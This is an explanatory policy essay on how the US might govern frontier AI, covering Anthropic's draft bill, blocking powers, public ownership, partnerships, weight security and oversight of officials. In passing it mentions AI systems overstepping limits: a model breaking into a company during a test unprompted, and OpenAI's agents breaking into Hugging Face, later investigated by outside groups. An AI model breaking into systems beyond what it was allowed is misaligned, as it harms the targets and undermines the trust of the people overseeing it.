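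Courts can already review a government's decisions, but they may act too late. In early March 2026, Anthropic sued over the Defense Department's claim that the company threatened the department's supply chain. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that on 26 March a federal judge paused the government's ban on using the company's technology, then put her order on hold for a week so officials could appeal. A court that took as long over the June directive might have ruled after the directive had ended. Anthropic's draft would avoid this by making the government go to a judge first.

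If Congress had already passed the draft, the Commerce secretary might not have been able to take Fable 5 offline with a letter. That would depend on whether courts decided that the new procedure replaced the department's powers under export law. If it did, the model would have stayed on sale while a judge heard the evidence. That delay protects against a mistaken order, but it does the most harm when officials are right about the danger. A law could allow an emergency order that lapses after a few days unless a judge approves it.

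### Delay and skill

David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, thinks pre-release approval would be slow. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He pointed out that US regulators take years to approve new medicines and aircraft, and predicted that China would win if AI had to go through the same process.

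Developers do release models quickly. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If a testing team needed 30 days for each and tested them one at a time, it would take four months to get through about five weeks of releases. Sacks' criticism applies much more to a licence than to a power to block, since models would not have to queue under Anthropic's draft. Amodei's mandatory tests could create a queue. Congress could prevent this by letting a developer release its model if the regulator missed a deadline, but a regulator without enough experts would then let through models it hadn't properly examined.

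A regulator also has to know when a developer is hiding something. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that developers could easily game mandatory risk reports. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California's law and another for its own use. If a company can satisfy the law with a document that doesn't guide its decisions, officials will learn little from it. thezvi still supports mandatory tests and audits, but asks what would make them enforceable.

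### Rules that suit the developers

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that strict regulation of frontier developers lets the existing ones write the rules and keep newcomers out. He thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too strict for its competitors. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the company's draft made him "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc's article in The Next Web. Safety advocates such as Calvin think the draft is too weak.

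The size thresholds in Anthropic's framework address part of Le Pogam's complaint. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a small research budget would not have to comply unless it grew large enough to compete at the frontier, and by then it could probably afford lawyers. But a company just below the threshold might decide to stay there, and Anthropic could still benefit if the rules fitted its existing procedures better than its rivals' procedures.

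Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, also sees commercial interest in Anthropic's position. In July Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, but Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not. Masnick argues that Anthropic opposes a ban in name but wants to ban what makes these models good. Anthropic would gain from less competition, but even with nothing to sell it would have a reason to worry about published weights, because nobody can recall them.

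Anthropic's draft bill is easier to judge by its contents than by the company's motives. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also worries that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Amodei's November outline is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would let officials stop Anthropic's own training and would not protect the company from lawsuits. Investors seemed unconcerned, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent the day he published it, although a one-day rise can have many causes.

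### Foreign models and the abuse of power

An American judge could order Anthropic to switch off a hosted model, but could not make a Chinese developer stop training its own or delete copies of an open-weight model from people's computers. Blocking an American model would therefore mostly delay access to its capabilities for a few months, until open-weight models caught up, and officials would have to justify each block by what that delay achieved.

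Slowing research could also reduce the American lead. Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a developer trained two much stronger models a year, waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would keep its researchers from using their newest model for about four to six months of that year. They could keep working with the previous model, so they would lose less than four to six months of progress. Nobody knows how much this would slow them, and the case for the waiting period depends heavily on the answer. Amodei would combine the waiting period with tighter controls on chip sales to China and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, to slow China's developers as well.

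Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. A president could use such a power against a company that had refused a military contract or criticised the government. The dispute over Anthropic's supply-chain label shows why people worry about this, although no court had issued a final ruling when the judge paused the ban.

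Officials have less room for abuse when they must prove a specific danger to a judge and publish their reasons. But a test as narrow as the one in Anthropic's draft also limits honest officials. They couldn't block a model likely to cause $900 million in damage, or one that posed a serious danger from something other than the three listed causes. Congress could make the power more useful by lowering the threshold while still requiring officials to prove the danger to a judge.

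### Models, uses or companies

Lawmakers also disagree about what a law should cover. The EU AI Act focuses on individual models and singles out those that took the most computation to train. This rule is easy to apply because the developer knows how much computation it used. But computation is a poor measure of danger. Any threshold goes out of date as training methods improve, and a small model trained specifically for hacking may be more dangerous than a large one used mostly to write emails.

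A law could instead punish harmful uses, such as breaking into computers or building weapons, whichever model the person used, and leave harmless uses alone. Many of these harmful uses are already illegal. Such a law works best when officials can find the user and the harm is small enough for a penalty afterwards to make sense. It is much less helpful against an epidemic, or against a model that breaks into a company during a test without any user asking it to.

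Rules for companies would cover everything a large developer does, including experiments on models it never sells. Officials would not have to decide whether each new version counted as a new model, which is difficult when Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos. But a small company could download an open-weight model and train it to be more dangerous while staying below any revenue or research spending threshold.

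Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches, with one threshold for the model and another for the company. This keeps the burden on a few large developers, but because both thresholds must be met, the framework misses anything that either approach would miss alone. Congress could instead use company size to decide who must report and admit evaluators, and a model's measured abilities to decide what officials may block. A developer just under the spending limit could then avoid regular inspections, but officials could still block its models based on their abilities.

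### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and the new Congress meets in January. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. A bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members, also plans to help write bills.

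Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would normally need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. President Trump could then veto it. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". His officials also stopped two models in June without asking a judge, which gives him a particular reason to reject a law like Anthropic's draft.

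A law therefore probably needs Republican support from the start. Thune and Cruz's work with Klobuchar suggests that some Republicans would support a bill about catastrophic risks. Trahan may get a stronger FRONTIER Act through the House without Obernolte, its Republican co-author, but losing him would make a veto harder to override. Rules on testing and incident reporting look easier to pass than a broad power to block models. If a bill does include a blocking power, a narrow one that requires a judge's approval looks easier to pass than one that a regulator can use alone.

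States may act first. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and the president can't veto a state law. But a state can't give a federal agency the power to block a model. Developers would also face several sets of rules at once, which would give them a reason to accept a stricter federal law if it replaced the state ones. Amodei now says Congress should mostly refuse that exchange.

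## Should a government own or run AI developers?

A government with the power to block models would still leave developers to decide what to build. If it owned or ran a developer, officials could also decide which models to train, who may use them and how to protect them. But many proposals for public ownership would leave nearly all of these decisions with the company.

### From a small stake to a full takeover

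The mildest form of government ownership is a minority stake. The US government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during President Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation (Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, 2026). In October Anthropic instead promised 5 per cent of its shares to a fund for public purposes, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Anthropic would own the fund, so the government would get no votes.

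A "golden share" lets its holder veto certain decisions, however little of the company it owns. The Trump administration obtained one in US Steel. Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some people want governments to hold golden shares in AI companies, with a veto when public safety is at risk. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) describes a much more far-reaching plan from Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions.

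Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that a government with such stakes is like a referee who owns part of the teams. If it owned half of a developer, it would bear half of any profit lost by delaying a model. But it would also have to deal with the damage from a dangerous release, so it would have more reason than a private shareholder to accept that loss.

Officials can also direct a company without owning any of it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill the government's orders before other customers'. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues think the president could use the act to claim Nvidia's chips, pool several companies' computing power, or make developers take part in defence work. Belfield reads the act more narrowly, as mainly a way for the government to get its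 orders filled first. The act would be a weak basis for taking over a whole company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

The government could also own the site and hire a contractor to run it, as the Energy Department does at the Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore laboratories. In a formal partnership, companies and governments agree on who pays, who decides and who may use the models. Under full nationalisation, the government owns the developer and appoints its managers.

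| Form | Training | Customers | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting stake | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides |
| Golden share | Company, unless officials veto | Company, unless officials veto | Company, unless officials veto |
| Emergency orders | Company, after filling government orders | Company, with the government first in the queue | Company, plus any rules attached to the orders |
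| Government site, run by a contractor | Officials set the aims | Officials | Officials set the rules |
| Partnership | By agreement | By agreement | Officials, at least for secret work |
| Full nationalisation | Officials | Officials | Officials |

### The case for public control

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a few rich men should not control a weapon of mass destruction. He says people inside the companies describe the technology in similar terms. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ackerman finds it perverse that researchers who believe this keep building the technology for private employers. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier article in his newsletter Forever Wars, argues that only the state has enough power to stand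 up to these companies.

If Hubinger is roughly right, leaving the decision to shareholders is hard to defend. But changing the owner doesn't make the technology less dangerous, and voters would control it only through whoever held office. Ackerman hopes for a resurgent left, but nationalising the developers in October 2026 would have put them under the Trump administration.

Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, so courts would probably reject his plan. Confiscation would also wipe out the shares that make up much of the staff's pay, and the government couldn't make the researchers stay.

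In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose waiting until investors lose faith in the companies before nationalizing them. They argue that a takeover would then cost much less, and that the models could serve democratic aims instead of profit. Investors have not lost faith in Anthropic so far. It listed its shares in November, and they rose sharply at the end of the month.

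#### The Tennessee Valley comparison

Kim compares AI with electricity. During the First World War, the US government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make ingredients for explosives. Henry Ford bid for the site in 1921 and promised a million jobs, but Congress turned him down. The government later set up the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned company that expanded public control of the region's power and helped keep prices down. Supporters of a similar body for AI want the government to do more to manage computing capacity, electricity and data, as well as models for defence and code-breaking.

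Public electricity utilities show that a public body can serve ordinary customers for decades. But Lockwood objects that a utility is tied to the people who live near it, while AI companies compete worldwide. A public developer would also have to keep replacing its models or lose its customers, because models go out of date and electricity doesn't. The comparison with utilities works better for public data centres, which several developers could rent, than for a public developer.

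#### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that start-ups could not protect superintelligent AI from China's spies and that the government would have to step in. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, he expected developers and cloud companies to join a formally voluntary but government-organised consortium. He also expected the Pentagon and Congress to be debating a government project by 2026 or 2027, and some form of it to exist by 2027 or 2028.

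By December 2026 events partly resembled this. Officials had delayed two developers' models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act during his contract dispute with Anthropic. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman said in March that it might be better if the government built human-level AI, but he didn't think this was likely on the current path. But the developers were still private companies, and the government had not merged them into a national project.

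Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation has already begun, because he counts public stakes, subsidies and export controls as part of it. That definition is too broad to be much help here. After the June order, Anthropic still decided what to train next, which it could not do if the state owned it.

### Two plans for a partnership

Zelikow and colleagues, who include a former head of Google and the president of RAND, do not think governments can match AI companies' money, staff and experience. They want companies to do defence work for the United States and its allies, such as finding out what an enemy could do with an advanced model. This work would sometimes involve deliberately building dangerous models, which no company would do for profit. They advise against relying heavily on nationalisation or force, and leave open whether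 governments should eventually lead the development of human-level AI.

Under this plan, developers would keep selling their models. In return for public support, they might have to serve all customers on fair terms, as railways must. The government could also limit their expansion into related businesses, so that they don't use public money to drive out competitors. Some companies might put the secret work in a separate subsidiary, although this would be expensive and hard to manage.

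Belfield's plan would change the industry much more. The United States and its allies would pay for a shared computing centre on American soil, which US security agencies would protect. They would start with one pilot model and build larger centres if it went well. Later, chip makers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the project. Private developers could join, train smaller models, or build products on the project's models.

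Belfield suggests two ways for the project to serve customers. It could run the models itself and sell access to users in member countries, or it could send the weights to licensed companies, which would adapt the model and sell access in their own countries. He compares the second option to shipping enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. Licensed copies would need much stronger protection than this comparison suggests, because inspectors can weigh uranium to see whether any is missing, but copying a file leaves the original intact.

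### Would state control keep the weights safer?

Belfield ranks a national project first for security, an allied one second and private companies last. A government can investigate its staff more thoroughly than a company can, and its spies may learn of an attack in advance. RAND thinks that no developer could reach its top security level, SL5, without substantial government help. But the government could give that help without owning the developer, since private companies already build secret weapons under the government's security rules.

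Classified programmes have also had serious thefts. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had armed guards and kept most workers ignorant of its purpose, but Soviet spies still got in. Belfield names Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, as perhaps the most important, but several others were Americans, so excluding foreigners would not have been enough. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor, took a large number of secret files from the NSA. A few years later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools. In 2017 hackers used one of them in an attack that disrupted British hospitals, and the US and British governments blamed North Korea.

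These cases don't prove that governments protect secrets worse than companies do. Intelligence agencies face stronger attackers than most companies do, and the public rarely hears about the attacks they stop. But a theft of weights could do damage sooner than the theft of the bomb's design did. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb in 1945, and the Soviets still needed four years to produce the plutonium and test one. A state that stole a model's weights could start using them as soon as it had the chips and the right software.

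A single national project would give the government fewer sites to guard, but a spy who got in might find every important model in one place. If the project served millions of customers, it would still need many copies of the weights on machines that answer requests from the internet. Most of the security improvement would come from ending or reducing public access to the models, whether the government or a company owned them.

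#### Paying for a closed project

Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. A government that closed the service would save the cost of running it, but would have to raise the rest of the money for training through taxes or borrowing. Zelikow and colleagues doubt that public money could replace private investment on the scale required. Belfield thinks even the richest companies may struggle to pay for future computing centres, which is one reason he wants allies to share the cost.

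The project could keep its best model secret and sell older ones, but customers mostly pay for new models, as Anthropic's revenue shows. If the government waited six months before selling each model, it would compete with open-weight models of similar ability that customers could download for free. It would have to either sell its newest models, and face the risks that private developers face now, or pay for most of the training itself.

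### Slower work, fewer foreigners and wary allies

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes even small government stakes in AI developers. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, while officials would have to guess which companies and methods deserve support. He also expects well-connected companies to win favours. Governments can pick the wrong companies; if the United States had bought its leading AI developers in 2020, it would have missed Anthropic, which started in 2021. Thierer prefers ordinary taxes and general regulations, but these would do little to protect a model from a foreign intelligence service.

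State control would probably slow research. Belfield describes government sites that ban common office software and vet employees' finances, drug use and sex lives. Staff might need permission to attend a conference abroad. Private developers would face many of the same burdens if they tried to reach SL5, so these burdens result mostly from strong security rather than public ownership.

Foreign staff would be more likely to be excluded under state control. American companies generally can't refuse to hire someone for not being a citizen unless the government requires it, but many government sites admit only citizens. Many of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and a project that excluded them could lose some of its best people to its rivals.

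Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. During the Cold War, American officials overestimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had, and Belfield blames this partly on how few people could check the evidence. Leicht gives a recent example of outside scrutiny, in which two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He fears that if the government locked AI development down, an intelligence agency with less expertise would do that work instead.

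Allies have reason to worry that an American project would exclude them. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project scientists and research, but the United States shut them out after the war. Belfield thinks allies would have some bargaining power this time, because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. They could withhold these from an American project and start a project of their own. But several of them depend on the United States for their defence, so he doubts they would.

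### Who would control the controllers?

Ackerman wants the technology to be accountable to voters, but even most elected officials may be unable to oversee a secret project. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept it from most of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Leicht worries that AI could make such secrecy permanent. A government with the best models could use them to watch other developers, track advanced chips and improve its own models faster than anyone else. States failed to suppress strong encryption in the 1990s because people could copy the software freely, but AI depends on huge data centres that officials can find and control.

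Belfield replies that power over AI is already concentrated. In 2024 only four or five giant technology companies and their partners could afford to compete at the frontier. The public can vote out a president but not a chief executive. This is a good argument for public oversight, but not for giving one part of the government sole control, because a president who controlled the best AI could use it to stay in power.

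Leicht expects governments to tighten their control whatever critics say, so he proposes dividing that control among several bodies:

- Civilian agencies would keep a share of the work, so that decisions don't all disappear into the classified world.
- Congress would pass at least a basic law soon, before another crisis leads it to hand the president broad powers in a hurry.
- Independent evaluators would test models and build up enough expertise that officials couldn't claim only the NSA understands them.
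- An investigator like the one for plane crashes could demand evidence after an accident but could not regulate companies.
- Whistleblowers would get stronger protection, including those who work on joint projects between developers and the military.

Several bodies can also obstruct one another, as government agencies did over Fable 5, so Leicht's plan would need a rule for who decides when they disagree. Evaluators without security clearances can't see classified evidence, so they can't challenge it. Leicht admits that his plan wouldn't stop a government determined to take control, but he thinks many officials don't want control and would accept a workable alternative.
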